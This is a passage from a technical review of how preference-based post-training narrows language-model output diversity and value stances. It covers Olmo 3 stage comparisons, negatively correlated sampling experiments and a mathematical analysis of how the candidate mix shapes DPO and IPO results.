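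The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when prompted to, although this happened later in free-form answers. As one-sided training continues, asking for a rare view may stop working, which could make such views harder to show to raters. However, the experiment isolates a single value, while commercial training mixes many objectives.

### Where diversity disappears during training

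In an early study by Kirk and colleagues (2024), as described by Skobelev and colleagues, RLHF with PPO reduced diversity in summaries, both among responses to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction following. More recent studies can examine each training stage separately because some developers now release intermediate versions of their models.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* is the most detailed of these studies. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured diversity by the variety of word sequences, the distance between embeddings, logical disagreement between responses, and the effective number of different responses.

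The versions belong to three lines. The Think line began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three stages with data from more sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The rewards in this last stage came from automatic checks, not from a model of raters' preferences.

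The table shows how each stage changed diversity of meaning, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct line, which still had more to lose. The poem scores from Tulu 3 follow a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning removed about 54% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed about 22% of it. The stage at which diversity disappears therefore seems to depend on how much the earlier stages left. It may also depend on the breadth of the data, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* proposes, but the comparison can't isolate this effect because Instruct's supervised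 stage both used broader data and retrained a model that had already collapsed. Either change could explain why that stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity of meaning in the Think line, mostly on code and summaries. The RL-Zero models lost only a little diversity, even though their training had no KL penalty, but this may be because they didn't change much from the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% of answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their small loss may therefore be weaker evidence against inevitable collapse than it seems.

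Most of the collapse would not have shown up in measures of wording. When the Think models wrote stories, the diversity of their word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GX-Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small Qwen model that they trained on real users' prompts with a reward model. Under two standard methods, the diversity of word sequences rose by a fifth or more, and diversity of meaning fell by about an eighth.

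On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Its responses still contradicted one another often enough to pass the study's threshold for logical disagreement, but the Instruct model's responses did not. The Instruct line therefore became more uniform both in the positions it took and in how it expressed them. Karouzos and his co-authors couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence, and none of their measures identifies which views were lost.

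When a single token decides the answer, a trained model can pick the same option almost every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. The paper traces this to post-training aimed at instruction following. For some prompts, the log-odds in favour of the top option exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Sampling at temperature 2 would halve log-odds of 14 to 7, which is still about 1,100 to one.

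### How much of the narrowing is wanted

Losing diversity can improve a model. For example, a model that stops making a dozen different arithmetic errors becomes both less varied and better. Dierking and colleagues note that post-training is meant to narrow behaviour, because it should make good responses reliable and bad ones rare. But the same pressure also removes legitimate alternatives.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures the fall in diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all responses and over the correct ones alone. Any fall that remains among the correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest comes from having fewer wrong answers. Removing wrong answers accounted for more than 90% of the fall on HumanEval and 62% on MBPP, which are both sets of programming problems, and for 36% to 43% in mathematics. The share was only about 17%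 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

Nobody can do this calculation for the café question because it has no answer key. The closest substitute is the story comparison, where another language model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although their stories were 63% less diverse in meaning. A reader who wants one story is probably better off with the final models, but a rater learns less from comparing four of their stories because they have so much in common. On questions of value, the missing alternatives may be ones that some raters would have chosen.

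### Similarity between different models

Models from different companies resemble one another, which may limit the variety a developer gains by drawing candidates from several. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and found both repetition within each model and convergence between models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that models sometimes converged on identical phrasing. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to embedding scores applies here too, but four out of five of the responses about time that they pooled from 15 models still mentioned a river.

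The resemblance has several plausible causes. Developers pretrain on overlapping collections of web text, so the same responses are likely to be typical for many base models, and raters who favour typical text would push all of these models in the same direction. In the HelpSteer test, probabilities from either Llama or GLM, which come from different companies, predicted which responses people rated as more helpful. Developers also fine-tune on one another's outputs. For example, the example answers for Olmo 3's Instruct line came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. No experiment described here separates these causes. Whatever the cause, the resemblance limits what pooling can add, because another model helps only if it produces the rare kinds of reply at a different rate.

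## What raters cannot teach when the candidates are alike

If every reply to the café question advises frankness, a developer could replace all the raters with people who favour gentleness and still train much the same policy. Testing this requires reversing the rater's preference, first with similar candidates and then with varied ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose coverage counts showed how rarely models express traditional values, published training results that allow both comparisons. Their survey shows what people choose when the replies differ.

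### What people chose when the replies differed

YouGov, a polling company, recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose the best of four replies to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the replies, and professional translators put them into the local languages. One reply was the model's default. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model for different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked by hand one reply for each end and one balanced reply. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions from the World Values Survey research, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values.

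On the first dimension, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The second dimension was scored the same way, with self-expression at 1. A person's position was their average score on each dimension, leaving out any prompt where they chose the default reply. In every country these positions centred near "balanced", but many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The disagreement was within countries, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

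Some of this spread must be chance. Twenty prompts include about seven on each dimension, and Americans chose the default 61% of the time, leaving about three scored choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the three labelled replies, their averages over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24. Each model's position is an average over about 21 prompts per dimension, so models would look more uniform than people even if they were equally varied. But chance can't explain why people centred near "balanced" while nearly all 21 models, answering in English, fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

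Zhang and colleagues reported that models matched 41% of human preference scores. They calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both, so it is not the share of people who would choose a model's reply. Leaving out the default reply probably lowers the figure, because people who chose it were choosing what a model ordinarily writes. With those choices included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

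The models' lean also depends on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

### One judge and three sources of candidates

For the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the opening prompts from PRISM, which 1,500 people wrote in conversations with 21 models. They trained on 5,463 prompts and tested on another 608. GPT-4o acted as the rater, with instructions to favour one of the four values. The prompts and the judge stayed the same while the candidates came from three sources:

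- **One model:** Llama 3.3 70B wrote four independent replies at temperature 1.
- **21 models:** these were PRISM's original replies, which different models had written independently at temperature 1.
- **Negatively correlated sampling:** Llama 3.3 70B wrote four replies together.

The prompt for the third source was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by an instruction to begin each response with a marker. It named no particular value. Because the model writes all four responses in one text, it can base later ones on earlier ones. One kind of response then makes another of the same kind less likely, which can't happen when a developer samples each response separately.

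Avoiding repetition explains only part of the effect. The chance that a kind of reply appears in a set of four can't exceed the sum of its chances in the four positions. If each reply has the 4% chance of expressing traditional values estimated earlier, even perfect avoidance of repeats would raise coverage only from 15% to 16%. If the rate varies between prompts, coverage could reach at most about 22%. It rose to 60%, so the instruction must also have made traditional replies more common.

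The judge compared the four candidates in pairs, and the one with the best total became the chosen response. When candidates tied, the choice was arbitrary, so if all four replies were equally secular, the label contained no information about tradition.

Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of teaching the judge's preferences to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Prompt steering showed the model ten training prompts with their chosen responses, without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the chosen responses. The other two methods started from the fine-tuned model. DPO paired each chosen response with the three rejected ones. GRPO had the model write four new replies to each prompt, and the judge compared each reply with a random candidate from the dataset. When all four replies did equally well, they provided no training signal.

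Finally, the same judge compared each trained model with the original on the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means that training didn't move the model towards the desired value. The table shows the average win rate for each value across six fine-tuned models (three methods at two model sizes).

| Value the judge favoured | One model | 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
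| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the change as a rise in win rates from near chance to about 70–90%. That fits three of the values, but secular-rational win rates reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Prompt steering did worse than fine-tuning, except for self-expression. When the researchers steered the 8B model towards survival values with negatively correlated examples, it moved slightly the wrong way, winning only 43% of comparisons.

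Some of the GRPO results mix the effect of the candidates with that of the KL penalty. Models trained on the narrower datasets tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a stronger penalty. In four cases the one-model and negatively correlated runs had the same penalty, and the negatively correlated run still had the higher win rate in all four. For traditional values on the 8B model, the win rate rose from 51% to 83%.

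PRISM's candidate replies came from 21 models, yet training on them taught much less than training on four replies written together by one model. Recruiting better raters is unlikely to fix this. The judge was as single-minded as a rater can be and could barely teach tradition through PRISM's replies, so a panel of real people with mixed and milder views could hardly have taught more.

### The Community Alignment dataset

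Zhang and colleagues then collected human choices between more varied candidates. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, collected in two waves in 2025. The annotators were told to follow their own opinions rather than a rubric. They rated replies to ready-made prompts and also wrote their own, ideally about something that mattered to them.

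Each conversation had two to four turns, with four candidate replies per turn. In the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three replies together and a fourth as its default. In later turns, it wrote all four together. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same options. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, and 66% of comparisons were not in English.

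The sample is not fully representative. Every annotator had to know some English, education levels were hard to balance, and people over 55 struggled with the software. A subset of 2,215 annotators roughly matches target figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The candidates come from a single fixed model, so no annotator's choice changed what later annotators saw. The training experiment used PRISM's prompts and the GPT-4o judge, so it doesn't test what a model would learn from these people's choices.

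### When training changes a model's stances

A related weakness of standard preference datasets is that two responses may express the same values even when a rater clearly prefers one. The choice then teaches the model about style or accuracy instead. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Value Drifts*, and followed models' stances through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

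The researchers adapted prompts from PRISM into 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 contested topics. At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Drift is the change in a stance's average probability over a stage of training, given here in percentage points.

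Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Llama 3 3B became 38 points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model. Its neutrality was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became only 1 point more neutral and 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration, but the shifts matched the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, mostly because the assistant had refused to take a position, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

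Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They conclude that this caused little or no drift, but their UltraFeedback results vary by training method. DPO changed the supportive share by at most 7 points on abortion, immigration and climate action. But PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points, and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that uses no reference policy, raised it by 27. These two increases are smaller than the 38 points from fine-tuning on WildChat, but not negligible.

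Their explanation is the value gap, the difference in expressed values between the chosen and the rejected response. They gave each response three probabilities (support, neutral, oppose) and measured the gap as the Euclidean distance between the two responses' probabilities. The distance is 0 when the stances match and 1.41 when one response fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both standard datasets, most pairs had a distance close to 0.

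To see what a large gap would do, they had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supporting response as chosen throughout one version of the data and the opposing response as chosen throughout the other. The table shows the resulting changes on immigration for Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat, with UltraFeedback for comparison. Each cell gives the change in support, then the change in opposition.

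| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +11 / 0 | +2 / +10 | +18 / −1 |
| Large gap, support chosen | 0 / −1 | +53 / −2 | +15 / −3 |
| Large gap, opposition chosen | −2 / +8 | −6 / +46 | −6 / +2 |

The large value gap produced large drifts with DPO but much smaller ones with SimPO and PPO. Averaged over all 11 topics, DPO raised the chosen stance by 42 points when that stance was support and by 49 when it was opposition. The corresponding increases were 17 and 1 points with SimPO, and about 0 and 5 with PPO. On immigration, PPO and SimPO increased support more with UltraFeedback than with the data designed to teach it.

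Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives, and they found that PPO drifted further with a weaker KL penalty. Another likely cause is that DPO ran at a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two methods. PPO also has to sample its own replies, so a policy that almost never generates replies opposing immigration gives the reward model few of them to reward. DPO can learn from an opposing text that the policy would never have generated.

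PPO may be stable only from this starting point. In runs that began from the Alpaca model, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points when opposition was the chosen stance. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, which suggests a copying error for at least one of them.

### Why rater and candidate effects don't add up

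If the effects of raters and candidates were additive, changing the rater's preference would shift the policy by the same amount whichever candidates the rater saw. *Value Drifts* can't test this on its own, because Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels only on the data with a large gap. Zhang and colleagues' experiment includes all four combinations of rater preference and candidate set.

The table uses their DPO results for Llama 3.1 8B and shows how often the trained model's reply was more traditional than the original model's, counting ties as half. Where the judge favoured secular-rational values, the figure is 100% minus the published win rate.

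| Candidates | Judge favours secular-rational | Judge favours traditional | Effect of changing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, temperature 1 | 47.2% | 48.9% | 1.7 points |
| Negatively correlated | 29.9% | 81.2% | 51.3 points |

Reversing all of the judge's preferences moved the model by less than 2 percentage points when the candidates were similar and by 51 when they were varied. The pattern also holds in log-odds, where the two differences are 0.07 and 2.3, so it doesn't come from using percentages. Varied candidates had no fixed effect of their own, since they made the model more traditional under one judge and less traditional under the other.

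A small calculation shows why the two effects multiply. Let c be the share of pairs that contain a contrast between traditional and secular replies, and let h be the probability that a rater picks the kind they favour when they see both. In all other pairs, the choice says nothing about tradition. The traditional reply's wins minus its losses, as a share of all pairs, are then

c(2h − 1) if the rater favours tradition, and −c(2h − 1) if the rater favours the secular reply

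Replacing one rater with the other changes this margin by 2c(2h − 1). With h at 90%, the change is 80 points if half the pairs contain a contrast, but only 6 points if 3.9% do, as happens when one kind of reply makes up 2% of the replies. If c is zero, the choice of rater makes no difference. A much larger dataset could partly make up for a small c, since rare contrasts accumulate, but PRISM's 5,463 training prompts weren't enough here.

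The figures below extend the comparison to the other dimension and the larger model. Each is the number of percentage points the DPO model moved when the judge's preference was reversed.

| Dimension and model | One model | 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational, 8B | 1.7 | 9.0 | 51.3 |
| Traditional or secular-rational, 70B | 0.8 | 4.8 | 45.6 |
| Survival or self-expression, 8B | 18.5 | 24.8 | 76.6 |
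| Survival or self-expression, 70B | 17.1 | 21.5 | 72.3 |

Raters had some influence over survival and self-expression values even when the candidates were all one model's ordinary replies. This fits the earlier coverage counts, in which survival values appeared about twice as often as traditional ones. Candidates can therefore vary enough for raters to teach a model one value but not another.

The interaction also affects how to interpret studies of raters. Suppose a developer trains one model on choices by people who favour frankness and another on choices by people who favour gentleness, and the two models give almost the same advice about the café. This could be because the groups agree more than expected, or because nearly all the candidates were frank. The developer would need a comparison with more varied candidates to distinguish these explanations.

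### Would human raters show the same pattern?

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by saying they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whatever those were. The design is sound for that purpose, and it makes the failure with similar candidates quite convincing. The successes are harder to interpret, because a model could win by picking up cues that GPT-4o associates with tradition. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for survival.

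People are also less consistent than a fixed judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where a PRISM annotator had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the 683 pairs, but the median annotator's rate was 56%, so the result depends heavily on how one averages. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Many of the conflicts involved trivial exchanges like this, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two clearly different pieces of advice.

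Random inconsistency would weaken the rater's influence without removing the interaction. If h falls from 100% to 80%, the factor 2h − 1 falls from 1 to 0.6, whatever the value of c. A deeper problem is that people may not have a settled preference before they see the options. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of psychological research in which people construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The candidates would then affect what raters want as well as what they can express, and an experiment with a fixed judge leaves out the effect on what they want.

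The two value dimensions are coarse. They come from survey questions on subjects such as the importance of God and national pride, and a person asking for help talking to their mother may care more about tone than about either. This coarseness strengthens the negative result because if models can't learn even such broad differences from a dataset, its coverage is clearly poor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker because they didn't show that negatively correlated sampling helps with many other kinds of preference.

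Prompting for diverse values may also produce caricatures. The judge only had to pick the more traditional reply, so a reply could win because it was exaggerated, while a person with mildly traditional views might prefer the balanced one. The data in *Value Drifts* are more extreme still, because Qwen was instructed to hold a strong position and reflect it in every response. When asked how to handle violent criminals, it called the death penalty "a just and necessary measure" in one version and recommended rehabilitation in the other.

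Prompting for variety can also produce replies that a real person could prefer. When GPT-4o wrote its four replies to the procrastination prompt together, one treated procrastinating as a sign of needing a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested trying it for five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. For Community Alignment, the researchers also told the model not to open with phrases like "As a X", which would have labelled a reply as a type.

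The survey gives some indirect evidence about how people react. In every country, the default reply received more than 25% of the choices, the share it would have received if all four replies had been equally attractive. People may have shared the default's values or found it more natural than the prompted replies, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Yet in India and Brazil most choices went to a prompted reply, even though the researchers had picked these replies to differ in values. Community Alignment's first turns allow a closer check, because each compares three replies written together with an ordinary one, and many include the annotator's reasons.

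## How the mix of candidates changes the result of a single round

The mix of candidates can decide which reply to the café question the trained model favours, even if raters see every kind of reply and their preferences never change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect mathematically for one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Response *i* makes up a share μ_i of the samples, and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The shares vary while the preference matrix P stays the same. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses, so neither chance nor the limits of a network can explain a difference in the result.

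### When the mix makes no difference

DPO minimises an average loss over pairs, weighting each pair by how often raters see it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, one set of scores reproduces every probability in the preference matrix. These scores minimise the loss for each pair separately, so they also minimise every weighted average of the losses. DPO's optimum therefore stays the same even if raters see one pair a thousand times as often as another, as long as the mix has full support, meaning that every response has a share above zero. The same is true of fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

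Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the mix only if the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. They consider a mix in which two responses make up almost all the samples, so the best scores have to match the raters' preference between those two. If the same scores are best under every mix, they must therefore match the raters' preference for every pair, which is what the Bradley-Terry model requires.

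With limited data, the mix of candidates affects how precisely a preference can be measured, even when the preference model's assumptions hold. If one kind of reply makes up 2% of the samples, about 390 of 10,000 pairs will compare it with a different kind. If raters are roughly evenly split, their measured preference then has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If that kind of reply made up half the samples, 5,000 pairs would include the comparison and the standard error would be 0.7 points.

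### Replies that no comparison links

Comparisons determine only differences between scores, and only for responses that some chain of comparisons connects. Suppose raters compare reply A with B and reply C with D, but never A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predicted choices in these comparisons, so the new scores fit the data equally well. But with η at 1, the change multiplies the policy's odds of producing C rather than A by about 148. Under the Bradley-Terry model, enough comparisons between B and C would determine the score difference between the two pairs by linking them.

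A similar lack of comparisons between answers to different prompts does no harm, because the policy never has to choose between, for example, an answer about a café and an answer about immigration.

Developers often collect only one pair per prompt, so raters compare very few of the possible replies. The network generalizes to the rest by treating similar texts similarly. This can raise the probability of a reply that nobody compared, as in an example adapted from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), *The Importance of Online Data*. Each reply has a bluntness score and a gentleness score. A blunt reply is (1, 0), a mixed one is (½, ½) and a gentle one is (0, 1). The policy starts with all three equally likely, and its log-probabilities depend linearly on the two scores. Raters compare only the blunt and mixed replies, and prefer the mixed one. If training lowers the weight on bluntness by 1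 and raises the weight on gentleness by 1, the blunt reply falls to 9%, the mixed reply falls to 24%, and the gentle reply, which nobody compared, rises to 67%.

Song and colleagues use this mechanism to explain how DPO can find a good response that is missing from the data while making both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. The result is good if raters would like the gentle reply best. But raters who thought the mixed reply was just right would have made the same choices, and training would have produced the same policy.

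### When no set of scores fits

The mix also matters when raters have compared everything but no single set of scores can describe their preferences. Consider three replies to the café question:

1. a frank reply;
2. encouragement with a few gentle questions;
3. plain encouragement without any questions.

Raters prefer the frank reply to the gentle questions 55% of the time and to plain encouragement 60% of the time. They prefer the gentle questions to plain encouragement 95% of the time, because both replies take the same approach and the gentle questions do it better. Raters are more divided over the frank reply because it takes a different approach.

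These preferences contain no cycle, and the frank reply beats both others. But they don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, under which the figures of 55% and 95% would imply that 96% prefer the frank reply to plain encouragement. DPO or a reward model can therefore only approximate these preferences, and the approximation depends on the mix of replies raters see. The table gives the best fit for two mixes, both with equal shares of the frank reply and the gentle questions.

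| Raters who prefer the first reply | True | Fit with 1% plain encouragement | Fit with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank over gentle questions | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Frank over plain encouragement | 60% | 79% | 74% |
| Gentle questions over plain encouragement | 95% | 76% | 81% |

When plain encouragement makes up only 1% of the samples, almost every informative pair compares the frank reply with the gentle questions. The fit is nearly perfect on that comparison but off by about 19 points on each of the other two. When each reply makes up a third of the samples, all three comparisons count equally, and the fit ranks the gentle questions above the frank reply, even though most raters prefer the frank reply. If the reference policy gives all three replies the same probability and η is 0.1, DPO then makes the gentle questions about 42 times as likely as the frank reply.

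More data would not correct this, since the fits already assume unlimited data. A preference model, which takes both responses as input instead of scoring each alone, can in principle learn all three percentages under any mix. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason for training on such a model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They add that if the data is limited or the model is imperfect, what it learns can still depend on the mix.

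### IPO and the 12.5% threshold

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) makes the effect of the mix easy to calculate. Its purpose is to avoid a kind of overfitting that affects methods built on the Bradley-Terry model. If raters always prefer one reply to another, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap is best. IPO uses a different loss for each recorded choice:

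( log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] − β/2 )²

Here β is 1/η, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. The squared term pulls the gap towards β/2, which keeps it finite even when raters are unanimous.

Minimising the average of this loss is equivalent to maximising

(average probability that raters prefer a response from π to one from μ) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is the usual objective with a particular score. A response's score is now its average win rate against the sampled candidates, (Pμ)_i, which is the sum of P_ij · μ_j over all responses *j*. The solution therefore has the same form as before:

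π*(i) ∝ π₀(i) · softmax(βPμ)_i

The softmax function exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total, which turns the list into probabilities.

In the café example, a reply counts as winning half its comparisons with its own kind, so the two leading scores are

frank: 0.50μ₁ + 0.55μ₂ + 0.60μ₃

gentle questions: 0.45μ₁ + 0.50μ₂ + 0.95μ₃

The frank reply's lead over the gentle questions is 0.05(μ₁ + μ₂) − 0.35μ₃. The shares sum to one, so this simplifies to 0.05 − 0.40μ₃, which is zero when μ₃ is 0.125. The gentle questions overtake the frank reply once plain encouragement makes up more than 12.5% of the samples, however the rest are divided between the other two replies.

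The table shows the policy that IPO produces from a uniform reference policy with β = 10, again with equal shares for the first two replies.

| Plain encouragement among the samples | Frank | Gentle questions | Plain encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.5% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 50.9% | 46.0% | 3.1% |
| 12.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 3.1% |
| 33.3% | 29.4% | 67.7% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 12.7% | 85.2% | 2.1% |

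Plain encouragement makes up about 3% or less of the trained policy's replies in every row, but its share of the samples determines which of the other two replies is more likely. Someone who examined only the final model would have little reason to suspect this influence. A weaker penalty magnifies the effect. With β at 100, the frank reply is 2.7 times as likely as the gentle questions when plain encouragement makes up 10% of the samples. When each of the three replies makes up a third of the samples, the gentle questions are about 4,200 times as likely as the frank reply.

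Ordinary sampling decisions could move a mix across such a threshold. A higher temperature might make plain encouragement more common, and screening out weak replies before rating would make it rarer. The order of the two leading replies reverses only if the mix includes a reply that does much worse against one of them than against the other. Pure nonsense wouldn't change which reply comes first, because the frank reply and the gentle questions would both beat it almost every time.

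The same threshold applies to DPO. At its optimum, each response's average win rate against the sampled responses is the same under the fitted scores as under the true preferences. A response with a higher fitted score also has a higher fitted win rate, so DPO ranks responses in the same order as IPO, relative to the reference policy, but with gaps of different sizes.

### What a choice of mix can guarantee

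Chen and colleagues prove that no mix fixed in advance, including equal shares for all responses, guarantees that IPO will rank the raters' overall favourite first. For any such mix, they construct preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO ranks another above it. For example, suppose there are three responses and the third makes up only 4% of the samples. If raters prefer the first response to each of the others 51% of the time, and the second to the third 99% of the time, IPO ranks the second highest.

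A developer who could adapt the mix to the preferences would do better. If one response beats all the others, some mix makes IPO give it the highest probability. The proof uses a mix that samples this favourite almost all the time, so almost every comparison is against it. The favourite wins half its comparisons against itself and every other response wins fewer than half against it, so the favourite has the highest average. If the preferences contain a cycle and there is no single favourite, there is still a smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside the group, and some mix makes IPO rank the whole group above the rest.

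The developer can't choose the mix without knowing the favourite. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating preferences from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. They also argue that suitable mixes are realistic, because people and well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often. But a mix made up almost entirely of one response yields few informative pairs. If the favourite makes up 95% of the samples, at most 9.5% of pairs compare it with anything else, so it could take a very large dataset to achieve the result guaranteed for unlimited data.

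Putting the whole list in the right order is harder. For some preferences that contain no cycle, the choice of mix can put the best response in any position except last. This happens when the best response beats each of the others only narrowly, while each of the others almost always beats those below it. If raters mostly compare responses with the worst one, the middling responses win nearly every time and rank above the best. For other preferences, no mix that gives every response some chance of being sampled produces the right order. Ranking the first response above the second can require sampling mostly from the top of the list, while ranking the third above the fourth requires sampling mostly from the bottom.

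The problem disappears if preferences are strongly transitive. If response A ranks above B and B ranks above C, strong transitivity requires that raters prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B, and at least as often as they prefer B to C. The better of two responses then does at least as well as the other when compared with every response, so IPO keeps the right order under any mix. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The café preferences fail it because the frank reply beats plain encouragement only 60% of the time, and it would need to do so at least 95% of the time.

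With IPO and a fixed mix of candidates, strengthening the raters' preference for one response over another never lowers the first response's odds relative to the second. This holds for any set of preferences.

### Why sampling good replies sharpens the policy

Even when the mix of candidates doesn't change how IPO ranks replies, it changes how much more likely IPO makes one reply than another. This happens under an exact Bradley-Terry model, where DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the mix. Suppose replies A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5. Raters then prefer A to B 73% of the time, and prefer either one to C more than 99% of the time. If C makes up 90% of the samples, A and B have almost the same average win rate, and IPO with β = 10 makes A only 1.3 times as likely as B. If C makes up 10%, IPO makes A 8 times as likely as B.

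Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. Shifting samples towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one gets its extra wins mainly against highly ranked responses. The exact condition is that, for every *m*, the better response's average lead in win rate against the top *m* responses is at least as large as its average lead against the whole list.

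They show that this condition holds for Bradley-Terry preferences with a few good replies and a long tail of poor ones. For example, suppose ten of 1,000 possible replies are good, and each good reply beats each poor one at least 99.3% of the time. The result then covers every pair of good replies if raters prefer the better one at least about 53% of the time, which is a mild requirement. The same shift can have the opposite effect at the bottom of the ranking, because two poor replies that almost always lose to a good one end up with nearly equal win rates.

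With IPO, sampling mainly from good replies protects the overall favourite from the kind of reversal in the café example, but it also makes one good reply dominate the others.

The theorem is weaker for DPO. It covers only small changes in the mix and a weighted average of the gaps, and its error term is negligible only when the gaps are large. Under these conditions, moving samples towards an even spread or towards the lowest-scoring response makes the policy less concentrated. The guaranteed effect shrinks to zero as preferences approach the Bradley-Terry model, as it must if DPO's optimum does not depend on the mix under that model. Chen and colleagues report that skewed sampling widened DPO's gaps in their experiments under a much broader range of conditions than the theorem covers.

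### Coverage for offline and online training

Earlier sections used coverage for how often a kind of response appears among the candidates. In the theory of learning from fixed data, the term describes how much more likely a new policy can make a response than the policy that supplied the data. Song and colleagues assume that the candidates come from the reference policy π₀ and define global coverage by the condition

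π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt *x* and response *a*

A policy could always give the least likely response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/10^100, and C must be at least 10^100. If truncation removes some responses from the candidates altogether, no finite C exists.

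Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, so responses that no nearby policy would make much more likely matter less.

The two conditions separate offline from online training. Offline methods such as DPO and IPO use only the recorded pairs. In this analysis, online RLHF fits a reward model to the same pairs, then samples new responses from the policy as it changes, scores each one and applies the KL penalty to it. Song and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so the difference they find doesn't come from scores that fit the preferences poorly.

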